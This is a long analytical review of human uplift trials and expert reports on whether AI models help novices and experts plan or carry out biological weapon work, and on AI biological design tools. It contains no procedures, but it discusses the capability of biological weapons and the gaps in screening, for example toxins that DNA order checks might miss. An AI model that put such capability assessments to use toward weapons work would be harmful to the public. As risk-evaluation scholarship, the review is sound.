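Uplift trials are a more direct measure of how much a person gains from using a model than the scores of models working alone. Two trials from early 2024 showed no clear benefit from AI. Trials since mid-2025 have shown large benefits, though some of the groups were very small and all the work was done on paper or on a screen.

### The two studies from 2024

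In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND, an American research institute, asked teams of three to play malicious groups and plan a biological attack. Three of the 12 main teams worked on each of four fictional scenarios, one with only the internet and two with a chatbot from summer 2023 as well. The researchers wanted every team to include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Eight experts in biology or security then scored the plans from 1 to 9, with 7 as the lowest satisfactory score.

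Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The study's figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 1.2 points worse with AI to about 0.8 points better. Even a gain of 0.8 would have left the average plan far from workable, so the result is decent evidence that those chatbots did not have a large effect for these teams.

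The researchers went further and concluded that planning such attacks was beyond what language models could help with at the time. Their evidence for this is weaker. One of the two chatbots refused many detailed questions, so the results partly reflect its refusals as well as its ability to help. Differences between teams also seemed to matter more than AI did. The highest score, 5.24, went to an extra team of language model specialists, and the researchers credited the team's careful reading of academic papers rather than the chatbot. That team also skipped the final round of scoring, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

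OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI noted that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects.

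Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 edition, describe the earlier RAND and OpenAI trials as finding "no or small" effects and discount them as small, possibly unrepresentative and quickly outdated. The last objection is the strongest, since both trials used models from 2023. Sample size was a bigger problem for RAND, which had only four teams in its comparison group. On representativeness, OpenAI acknowledged that its students were more educated and experienced than it had expected. Walsh (2024) had already argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither study was definitive and that both were more useful as guides for future research.

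### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic reported a much larger effect in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Anthropic hired the participants through two outside firms and calls them novices, but does not describe their training. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps.

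The internet-only group scored 25% on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 42%. Every participant made critical errors, but people with Claude made substantially fewer.

Anthropic gives each of the two main scores a range of plus or minus 13 points but does not explain what the range means. The gain is clearly larger than chance would produce if the range is the standard deviation (the typical spread between individuals), but borderline if it is the standard error (the uncertainty in a group's average). The ratio between the scores is less certain than the gain in points, and could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3 if the two scores are at opposite ends of their ranges.

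Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but close enough that Anthropic did not rule out serious help. No result in this trial could have reached 5, because the internet-only group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also set an alternative limit of 0.8 for "raw uplift", and if that means the difference between the two scores, it could not have been reached either.

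Another doubt is that Anthropic does not say whether its markers knew who had used AI, whereas OpenAI's markers did not know who had used GPT-4. OpenAI also warned that language models tend to write down more detail than people do, which could raise a score for completeness without making the plan better. Extra detail may account for some of the 38 points, but probably not all of them, given the drop in critical errors.

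Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the result as an update to RAND's and attributes the change to better models. Better models probably contributed, but RAND's teams worked for weeks with chatbots that often refused to help, while Anthropic's participants had two days and a model without safeguards. Comparing the two results therefore doesn't isolate the effect of better models. Anthropic's own trials are more informative because Deloitte applied the same marking scheme to three models. The ratio was 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. In groups this small, the first two could easily differ by chance, but the increase for Opus 4 is more convincing.

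### A "real-world" study on paper

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call this trial a "real-world uplift study" and report that AI gave "substantial assistance in bioweapon acquisition proxy tasks". The participants spent up to two days writing a document, though many readers will imagine laboratory work. They did not have to obtain materials, carry out a procedure or recover from a failed experiment. For similar reasons, Anthropic itself describes text-based trials as "substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios".

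"Real-world" probably meant only that real people took part, since the chapter elsewhere uses the term for uplift studies in general. "Proxy tasks" is confusing too, because it normally refers to harmless procedures, whereas Anthropic asked people to plan the dangerous project itself. "Planning trial" would have been more accurate.

### How much the 2026 edition depends on this trial

This is the only trial with human participants that the writers cite as evidence of a substantial benefit over the internet. Without it, the chapter would have only the RAND and OpenAI studies as trials of this kind, and the writers would have had to infer any benefit from tests of models alone. The chapter presents Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Opus 4 as a separate development, but Anthropic based that decision partly on the same result.

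Even without the trial, the edition has plenty of support for its claims about models' knowledge. But it depends on the trial for its claim that AI can provide "substantially more" help with weapons development than the internet. The change on that point between the 2025 and 2026 editions is based mostly on one company's test of a few dozen people at most.

The writers had few other trials to choose from. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), a table comparing seven AI companies, lists a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. The table omits OpenAI's 2024 study, presumably because it concerned a much older model.

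The writers criticize the older studies but do not raise the same objections to Anthropic's trial, although its groups were smaller than OpenAI's and consisted of hired contractors. When small trials find a significant effect, they tend to exaggerate its size. The writers partly address this by calling for larger studies, but they do so two pages after describing the trial.

### Evidence from outside the model developers

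Two later publications make the case less dependent on Anthropic. One, the AI Security Institute's trends report, came out in December 2025, too late for the 2026 edition. It reported that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology task.

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, published a broader trial in February 2026. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI could consult several leading models and compare their answers. The others could search the internet but had to avoid the AI summaries in search results.

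The researchers report that AI made novices 4.16 times "more accurate" (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, so it overstates the change in accuracy. After statistical adjustment, novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high.

AI's benefit varied a lot between tasks. On SecureBio's human pathogen test, the score rose from 10.4% without AI to 41.3% with it. On one coding task, it rose from 16.7% to 77.8%. But on a long virology design exercise, people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone in that exercise had received the published paper containing the main method. The researchers suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage because nobody had to find the right source. If they are right, AI may add less for someone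 who already has good documents or a knowledgeable adviser. The researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, which makes this result hard to interpret.

Only ten of the trial's 57 participants answered the questions on six of the eight sets, alternating between having AI and not having it. The results on the knowledge tests therefore depend heavily on how those ten people worked. Most of them had backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, and they typically did one coding task each. Some participants, though novices in biology, had experience of testing or prompting language models.

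Novices with AI scored higher than experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the experts had no AI, and the novices could spend up to 90 minutes on each virology question, at least three times as long as the experts. The trial therefore can't show how novices with AI would compare with experts who had AI or more time.

Novices often did worse than the models they were using. On a molecular biology test, for instance, they scored 25.3% with AI, while models working alone scored 49.2%. People who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This suggests that AI could help people more as they learn to use it well, even if the models stay the same.

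The researchers also conclude that safeguards barely hindered participants, since 89.6% of those with AI gave no indication of difficulty with them. This evidence is weak because the figure comes from software analysis of what participants wrote, and the same analysis recorded AI refusals for about 22% of participants in the internet-only group, who were not supposed to use AI.

Despite these problems, the later results are strong evidence that AI gives novices some help beyond what the internet provides on written tasks. They don't show how much of that help would carry over to a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a hands-on trial, warns that strong results on knowledge tests may overestimate AI's effect on physical work.

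### Whether novices or trained people gain more

Bengio and colleagues mention an "ongoing debate" over whether AI mainly helps novices or trained people, but only in the chapter's passage on gaps in the evidence. The only source they cite for it is a 2020 paper by Sandberg and Nelson, published two years before ChatGPT and before any of these trials. The edition's main statements about developers' tests mention only novices.

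The other reports also say little about trained people. The AI Security Institute's result is about non-experts, the United Nations panel's warning is about novices, and the National Academies committee did not compare trained and untrained people.

Anthropic has begun to test experts because its next level of safeguards concerns help for more capable groups, such as state programmes with moderate resources. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, includes a virology uplift trial in which people with PhD-level training scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial with 33 biologists at a similar level. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully viable.

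| Trial | Participants | Result with AI compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Novices, 8 to 10 per group | 63% against 25% |
| AI Security Institute, 2025 | Non-experts | 4.7 times the odds of a workable plan |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Just over 17% against about 5% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 students | 0.25 points higher out of 10, not significant |
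| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 12 teams with mixed experience | 3.30 against 3.52 out of 9, not significant |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts | 0.88 points higher out of 10, not significant |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | PhD-level biologists | 1.97 times the score |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 33 PhD-level biologists | 64% against 37% |

In Anthropic's trials, the ratio was 2.53 for novices with Opus 4 and about 1.7 for experts with Mythos Preview. This difference does not establish that novices benefit more, because the tasks, models and marking schemes differed, and because a group that starts with a lower score shows a larger ratio for the same gain in points.

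The experts in OpenAI's trial gained more than three times as much as the students, which seems to suggest the opposite, but only the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI declined to draw conclusions from comparing the two groups, partly because its students were not typical.

Mouton and colleagues added two teams with little knowledge of biology or language models. Both had a 2023 chatbot, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third lowest and the lowest of all 15. The chatbot did not bring these inexperienced teams up to the level of the better ones. The trial could not measure whether it helped them, because no similar team worked without one.

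A direct answer would require a trial that gives novices and experts the same task and the same model, with an internet-only group for each. OpenAI's trial came closest, but refusals differed between novices and experts, so the two groups could not be compared fairly.

Even that trial would not show whether trained people or novices matter more for the risk of an attack. Trained people start closer to a workable plan, so a modest gain could be enough for some of them to reach one. There are many more novices, but even a large gain may leave them with a plan that fails.

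## Trials in the laboratory

Making a biological weapon takes physical work as well as a plan, and few public trials have tested whether AI helps people with that work. The largest ran in the summer of 2025 and found that AI did not clearly increase the number of novices who finished. The AI Security Institute has reported stronger results but published very little about its methods.

### Why there are so few

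The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that research on AI and weapons is restricted by national security law, the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, classification, and the danger of spreading harmful knowledge. The first *International AI Safety Report* said that confidentiality agreements keep other findings private, and that experts worry about drawing attention to the more promising routes to a weapon.

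These limits matter most for hands-on trials, because a volunteer who succeeded at the real task would have made a dangerous agent. Researchers therefore use harmless proxy tasks and often separate the steps. In the 2025 trial, participants grew cells, assembled DNA and produced a virus as separate exercises with low-risk materials. Biosecurity and national security experts advised on the design and authorised publication. Separating the steps made the trial safer but less realistic, since a real project would have to join them.

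Such trials are also slow. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They warn that designing, approving and running such a study can take months, so nobody could repeat it for every new model.

### Tacit knowledge and material barriers

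Carrying out a plan takes practical skill (tacit knowledge), equipment, regulated materials and somewhere to work. The International Report series has come to express less confidence that a lack of skill will hold people back, though little hands-on evidence supported the change.

In May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* stated that access to information alone was not enough to make and deliver a biological agent, which had historically required specialised, hands-on expertise. Some experts theorised that AI had made this expertise less of a barrier, but no study had tested AI's help with practical laboratory tasks. Experts agreed that models able to interpret images and video would give better help during an experiment.

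Eight months later, there was still no public evaluation of novices doing laboratory work under AI instruction. The first full edition said this left the credibility of the risk open to "substantial debate". It also discussed the later stages of weapons development, where problems with mass production, stability and dispersal had caused failures in state-sponsored programmes. It judged that AI was lowering some of these barriers, but that these stages were still difficult. It added that laboratory robots might one day reproduce fine motor skills that people take years to learn, but nobody had systematically tested this for the skills needed in weapons work.

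In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that some laboratory skills that had served as barriers "may become more diffused". They cited the growing number of AI tools and the partial automation of cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. This was a prediction about technology rather than a finding about what novices could do.

By February 2026, the team had written that AI systems "can also provide some kinds of 'tacit knowledge'". It used o3's score on written virology questions as its example because it had no results from a large hands-on trial.

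The same edition reports that some experts still see equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures as significant challenges for novices. Two of the three works it cites for this view date from 2014, so they cannot show whether these obstacles have shrunk since chatbots appeared, though they may well be right about why past weapons programmes failed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a later review published in September 2026, still describes limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts, and calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed.

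The two published trials below provide evidence only about skill. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, so neither trial can show how hard it would be for a novice to get them.

### What the AI Security Institute reported

The AI Security Institute made three claims in its trends report that readers can easily run together.

The institute reports that models first wrote workable protocols by themselves in late 2024. Language models marked each protocol on a 10-point scale, where a score below five meant that an essential component was missing. To check the scale, the institute tested "select protocols" in a wet lab. In the executive summary, it omits "select" and says the protocols have "been proven feasible to implement". The institute does not say how many protocols it tested, how it chose them or who did the lab work. If experienced scientists did it, the check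 shows that the instructions were sound, but not that a beginner could follow them.

The institute also claims that non-experts had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol when they used AI. This is its best-supported claim about novices, because it comes with a comparison group and a confidence interval. The institute does not give either group's success rate, the number of participants, the time they had or the models they used.

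The institute says the wet-lab check covered protocols that models had written. It does not say that anyone tested the non-experts' protocols. Saying that non-experts used AI to write protocols that then worked in the laboratory would therefore combine two separate results.

The institute's third claim is that novices with a language model "can succeed" at difficult laboratory tasks, and that heavier users of the model did so more often. It bases this on its own unpublished studies. It gives no sample size, success rate, comparison group or measure of uncertainty, and it does not describe the tasks or define "novice". It says it aims to publish more of this work.

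Without a comparison group, success with AI is not evidence of uplift, because some novices might have succeeded anyway. The link between heavier use and success is also hard to interpret, because persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work, and people whose experiments are going well have more stages to ask about. The institute presents these studies as evidence that models' troubleshooting ability translates into "meaningful real-world assistance", which may be true, but outsiders cannot judge that from two sentences about them.

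### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues, most at the research organisation Active Site. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences, so these "novices" were new to the laboratory but not necessarily to biology.

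The researchers gave all participants four hours of training in how to use AI, then randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

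The trial had a stronger design than most earlier uplift trials. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was whether participants succeeded in growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group managed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

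With so few successes, the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's is very uncertain. Hong and colleagues estimate it at 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

In percentage points, which are more informative here, the study's figures imply a range from about 10 points worse with AI to about 7 points better. The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that AI would raise completion from 18.8% to 40.4%, and forecasters in a companion survey expected a rise from 12% to 27%. The trial is good evidence against gains that large for these participants and models, but it cannot exclude a doubling of a very low completion rate.

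The researchers acknowledge that the trial was too small for the tasks, which were much harder than their pilot tests had suggested. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

AI seemed to help most with growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was statistically significant. That comparison is weaker than it looks because it drops people after the random assignment and the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

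AI also helped people get further in tasks they did not finish. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of assembling DNA. Eight weeks is a short time to learn this work, so getting further could matter for someone able to keep trying.

### What the pooled estimate allows

Because few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in the trial, including a basic exercise in measuring liquids, in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Unlike a 95% confidence interval, this range has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions are right. Its upper limit matches the one for the main outcome only by coincidence.

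If 20% of novices succeed at a task without AI, the central estimate implies that about 28% would succeed with it. The interval runs from about 15% to about 52%, so AI could slightly lower the success rate, leave it unchanged or greatly raise it. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI provides at least some benefit.

The interval mostly excludes effects larger than 2.62. Zhang and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 4.16 for novices using AI on written tasks. This suggests that AI helps less with laboratory work than with written tasks, although the two trials used different tasks, participants and effect measures.

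The figure of 2.62 is not a firm ceiling. It comes from an analysis that the researchers chose after seeing the data, and which assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform estimates for the others. Some tasks also left little room for a large ratio. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been only 1.8. Easy tasks like this one can lower the average, and AI might make more difference to harder ones.

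The estimate also applies to a single task, while a real project involves many. If AI made each of three independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be almost three times as likely to succeed. The trial showed no sign of this, as the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for the three core tasks together. But only nine people finished the sequence, so the trial could hardly have detected such an effect.

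The interval reflects only the uncertainty about the models and novices in the trial. The researchers caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. Companies have since replaced all of the models in the trial.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller trial with ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet, and five had only the internet. Their task was a common exercise in which harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin.

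On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the exercise, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without it had completed the exercise, but one person in each group had produced no detectable protein. By the researchers' own test of success, the final result was therefore three with AI and two without.

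Experts also advised participants who got stuck, which probably helped both groups and makes the remaining difference hard to interpret. The researchers call the study a pilot with too few participants for statistical conclusions. They describe the results as consistent with uplift, but the results are also consistent with no uplift.

Neither trial had much chance of finding a difference. The Los Alamos exercise was easy enough, with expert help, for most of the internet group to complete the steps. The core sequence in the larger trial was so hard that almost nobody finished it. Both trials also recruited only beginners, so they provide no evidence about how much AI helps a trained biologist in the laboratory.

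| Test | Participants | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, writing a virology protocol | Number not published | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol | Comparison group, rate not published |
| AI Security Institute, hard wet-lab tasks | Number not published | Novices "can succeed" | No comparison published |
| 2025 trial, three core tasks | 153 | 5.2% | 6.6% |
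| 2025 trial, growing cells | 153 | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Los Alamos pilot, confirmed protein | 10 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

### How people used the models

The participants' experiences help explain why models that outscored virologists on written tests did not make novices competent in the laboratory. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Keeping cells free of contamination, or judging by eye whether they are healthy, may be easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

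The ordinary internet already conveys some tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected people without a mentor to struggle to grow cells, yet 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. An uplift trial measures only how much AI adds to what people can already do with the internet.

The models did worse when a task required exact details. They often suggested the wrong sequences or materials for assembling DNA. People with AI first requested materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. The AI Security Institute had found a similar weakness when it tested models alone on designing small circles of DNA. A novice is less likely than an expert to notice these mistakes or to know what to ask next.

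As the weeks passed, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

The interim report's expectation about images and video has had little support so far. In the larger trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and those who uploaded more were no better at growing cells. Early in the Los Alamos project, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT with video and voice and generally found it distracting. It also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to fix the problem, though users complained that its answers were too long. More recent models may be much better with images, since the AI Security Institute first saw models beat experts on picture questions in mid-2025.

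Hong and colleagues also found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they managed to grow cells. The institute found that heavier users did better, but the two results do not necessarily conflict, because the trial's confidence interval was wide enough to include a substantial positive link.

### Whether the reports took the trial into account

This is almost certainly the industry-funded trial whose results Bengio's team was still awaiting when it finished the 2026 edition. The team cited the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, which describes a large wet-lab study of non-experts that the forum was funding with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. Hong and colleagues thank both organisations for grants, and their trial's design matches that description. Each funder had one representative on the advisory board,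 and the researchers consulted them on parts of the design but kept control of it.

The results came out on 18 February 2026, too late for that edition. They would have been a reason to soften the team's statement that AI can provide "substantially more" help with weapons development than the internet, or at least to limit the statement to planning and written advice.

The AI Security Institute published its trends report two months before the trial's results appeared, and it does not seem to have published a new edition since. The United Nations panel could have used the trial in its July 2026 report, but it names no studies for its statement that AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold". If the panel was relying on this trial, its wording was too strong, because people with AI got further through the tasks but were no more likely to complete the core sequence.

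### How both sets of findings can be right

The institute's protocol result and the 2025 trial measured different things, so AI could greatly improve people's written protocols without making much visible difference in the laboratory.

Suppose 20% of non-experts can write a workable protocol using only the internet. At 4.7 times the odds, about 54% could do so with AI. If one in ten people with a workable protocol has the skill to carry it out, 2% of the internet group and 5.4% of the AI group would succeed. In groups the size of those in the 2025 trial, that would be one or two people against four. This difference would be too small to distinguish from chance, even though AI's full benefit in writing protocols had carried over to laboratory work.

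The benefit might also not carry over. Someone who can find a good published protocol or a clear video has less need for a model to write instructions. The internet group was free to look for both.

The institute's claim about bench work is also compatible with the trial. The institute says that novices "can succeed" with AI, and more than two thirds of the AI group in the trial succeeded at growing cells, as did more than half of the internet group. The findings would conflict only if the institute had compared novices with and without AI on similar tasks and found a large difference in completion rates. It may have made such a comparison, but it has not published one.

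For now, the institute's result is good evidence that AI helps non-experts write protocols, while the 2025 trial is better evidence of how novices performed in the laboratory. The trial makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but does not rule out a moderate one.

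## Evidence on specialised biological design tools

Trials with chatbots test whether AI helps people plan or carry out known techniques. Tools that design proteins and genomes raise a different worry, that a trained biologist could use them to make something more dangerous than what exists in nature. The National Academies committee examined this possibility in more depth than the other bodies did. It concluded that no tool could design a virus able to cause an epidemic. That conclusion still stands, but part of the reasoning behind it became weaker in September 2025, when researchers reported working viruses with AI-generated genomes.

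### Three levels of difficulty

The committee took three design problems in order of difficulty and, without running experiments, assessed what existing tools could do with each and whether anyone had the data to train better ones. Biologists usually design something, build it, test it and use the results to improve the design. The committee found that AI helped most with the design stage.

Single molecules, such as toxins, are the easiest of the three to design. The National Academies committee found that tools could already design new toxins and redesign known ones, possibly in forms that the usual checks on DNA orders would miss. It expected any harm to stay local because a toxin, unlike a virus, cannot copy itself or spread from one person to another. A researcher could ask for a molecule with a particular structure, but the tools could not fully predict how it would move and change shape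 inside a cell.

Changing an existing pathogen to cause worse disease is harder. Severity often depends on several parts of the pathogen and on how the host responds. Many viruses also tolerate few changes, so most alterations are likely to affect how well they survive. The committee thought AI tools might model a few narrow features related to severity. Some methods without AI can already predict individual traits of this kind, so AI accounts for only part of this capability.

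Designing a wholly new virus was the hardest problem and the one with the worst possible consequences. The committee found no tool that could do this and knew of no dataset suitable for training such a tool.

### Missing data and missing studies

The committee's case depended heavily on a shortage of data. Developers trained AlphaFold on about 200,000 protein structures, most of which individual laboratories had contributed over decades. No comparable dataset exists for the traits that make a virus dangerous. Researchers have deposited more than 15 million sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, for instance, but have measured the behaviour of only a small fraction of those variants.

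The committee's most useful comparison was with harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. Scientists have unusually good data on how these viruses' sequences relate to the cells they enter, but designers still had to generate many candidates and narrow them down over several rounds of laboratory work. Tools that could not produce a reliable design in one attempt with such good data were unlikely to do so for a dangerous virus with much poorer data.

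The committee also found a "distinct lack" of empirical research on the risks of biological tools, since most published assessments concerned chatbots. A few months earlier, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar view in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, describing research on both chatbots and biological tools as young and often speculative. They concluded that the available literature did not suggest an immediate risk.

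Few studies have looked for dangers from biological design tools, so the lack of evidence is only weak reassurance. The committee had a better basis for its negative findings, which rested mostly on known technical limits of the tools. But those limits can change quickly, and research on the tools' risks lags behind research on chatbots. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a more recent forum post, contrasts the growing number of tests and trials of general-purpose AI with the lack of some basic measurements for biological models.

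### Why designs still need a laboratory

Someone has to build and test a design before it can do harm. In its chapter on design, the National Academies committee wrote that the capabilities of AI models do not affect the bottleneck in physical production, but also that the tools can reduce laboratory testing to "a potentially manageable number" of rounds. Both statements can be true if "production" means physically making the agent and excludes the testing that comes first. A reader who saw only the first statement would underestimate how much the tools could help.

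In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues agree that AI-generated designs often fail and need real-world tests, but add that testing them is much faster than producing designs by hand, so the tools can still speed up research overall. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, judges that physical bottlenecks "still matter, but they are weakening". Most of its reasons are gaps in the controls on laboratories and suppliers, which would exist even without AI.

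The committee said that a tool whose designs needed almost no testing, or a better automated laboratory, would change its view of this barrier.

### The if-then approach

The committee wanted the US Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute to develop its proposed "if-then" strategy. If a particular new dataset or capability appeared, officials would check for the next development or assess the risk.

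The National Academies committee gave four examples:

| If this happens | Then officials should |
|---|---|
| Researchers establish clear links between viral sequences and severity of disease | Test whether AI models can predict or design those traits |
| Good data connect the genetic history of viruses with how outbreaks spread | Look for new models of how easily viruses spread |
| Models can infer from sequences what makes a pathogen harmful or contagious | Watch for attempts to modify existing pathogens |
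| Models could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning one able to copy itself | Assess the risk of weapons development |

The first two examples concern data because the committee regarded data as the leading indicator of new capabilities. A model cannot learn a relationship that nobody has measured, so a new dataset could give officials some warning. Watching for such signs also lets officials avoid restricting research because of a forecast alone. The committee stressed that the same limits hold back both medical and harmful uses, so it wanted officials to consider intent and practical obstacles as well as what a tool can do.

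The main weakness, which the committee acknowledged, is that nobody knows how much data is enough, so officials cannot tell how much warning a dataset would give them. The four examples also contain no numbers. The committee wanted the agencies to set the thresholds, and with words such as "clear", "robust" and "predictably", people could easily disagree about whether something has crossed one.

### Viruses with AI-generated genomes

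*Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models*, published by King, Driscoll and colleagues in September 2025, was the first serious test of the committee's judgement. A bacteriophage is a virus that infects bacteria. A genome language model learns patterns in DNA sequences, much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and can then write new sequences.

The team used such models to write whole viral genomes, then made viruses from them and tested whether they worked. BlueDot's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) reports 16 new viruses, several of them more infectious to bacteria than their natural templates. Designing a whole genome was much harder than designing a single protein because a virus's genes must work together for it to copy itself.

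In the 2026 International Report, Bengio and colleagues call the study "the first instance of genome-scale generative AI design", with the "important caveat" that the virus infects bacteria rather than humans. Their phrase "significantly modified virus from scratch" is confusing, because a modified virus has to start from an existing one. BlueDot mentions natural templates, which suggests that "modified" is more accurate, even though the model wrote complete genomes.

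The writers cite the study to support a broader statement, that biological foundation models can generate designs for "novel pathogens". This is technically correct, since a bacteriophage is a pathogen of bacteria, but many readers will think of human disease. The writers also say that some models can design novel pathogens "more harmful than their natural equivalents". Judging by its title, the paper they cite for this is about designed proteins that imitate how viruses evade antibodies. That supports a claim about parts of a virus better than one about whole pathogens.

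### Whether the study contradicts the committee

The answer differs between the committee's formal conclusion and its summary. The conclusion covers only agents that can replicate and spread "with epidemic or pandemic potential", which excludes viruses that infect bacteria (bacteriophages). The summary says more broadly that no available tool could "design a virus de novo", which includes bacteriophages.

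Even the broader sentence may be technically correct. Elsewhere, the National Academies committee describes de novo design as working "without a preexisting example", which excludes viruses based on natural templates. But an official who had read only the summary in March 2025 would probably have been surprised by the news in September.

The study is stronger evidence against the committee's reasoning about data. The committee thought existing viral sequences were unlikely to be enough to train a model that designs viruses, because the model would also need data on which sequences produce which traits. Genome language models learn mainly from sequences, so the result suggests that sequences can be enough to produce a working genome, at least for some viruses that infect bacteria.

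The bacteriophage research does not suggest that a model could choose how severe or contagious a human virus would be. Those traits depend on the immune system and on how people pass the virus to one another, and the data linking them to genetic sequences are still poor. Researchers can also test bacteriophages safely and cheaply, which makes it much easier to find designs that work. Someone trying to design a human virus would also need to test designs, which would be far more dangerous and legally difficult.

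The study bears most directly on the fourth if-then condition, which does not mention human viruses. The new bacteriophages can copy themselves, so the only remaining question is whether the model produced them "predictably", and the committee gave no success rate that would settle this. Since meeting the condition leads only to a risk assessment, officials would lose little by treating it as met. The study is a good reason to carry out that assessment, but not to dismiss the committee's conclusion about epidemics.

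### How many tools are dangerous, and who can get them

The committee judged the tools as a class. Researchers at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, tried to rate them individually in the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, published in September 2025. They identified 1,107 tools in 76 countries, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Developers had released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

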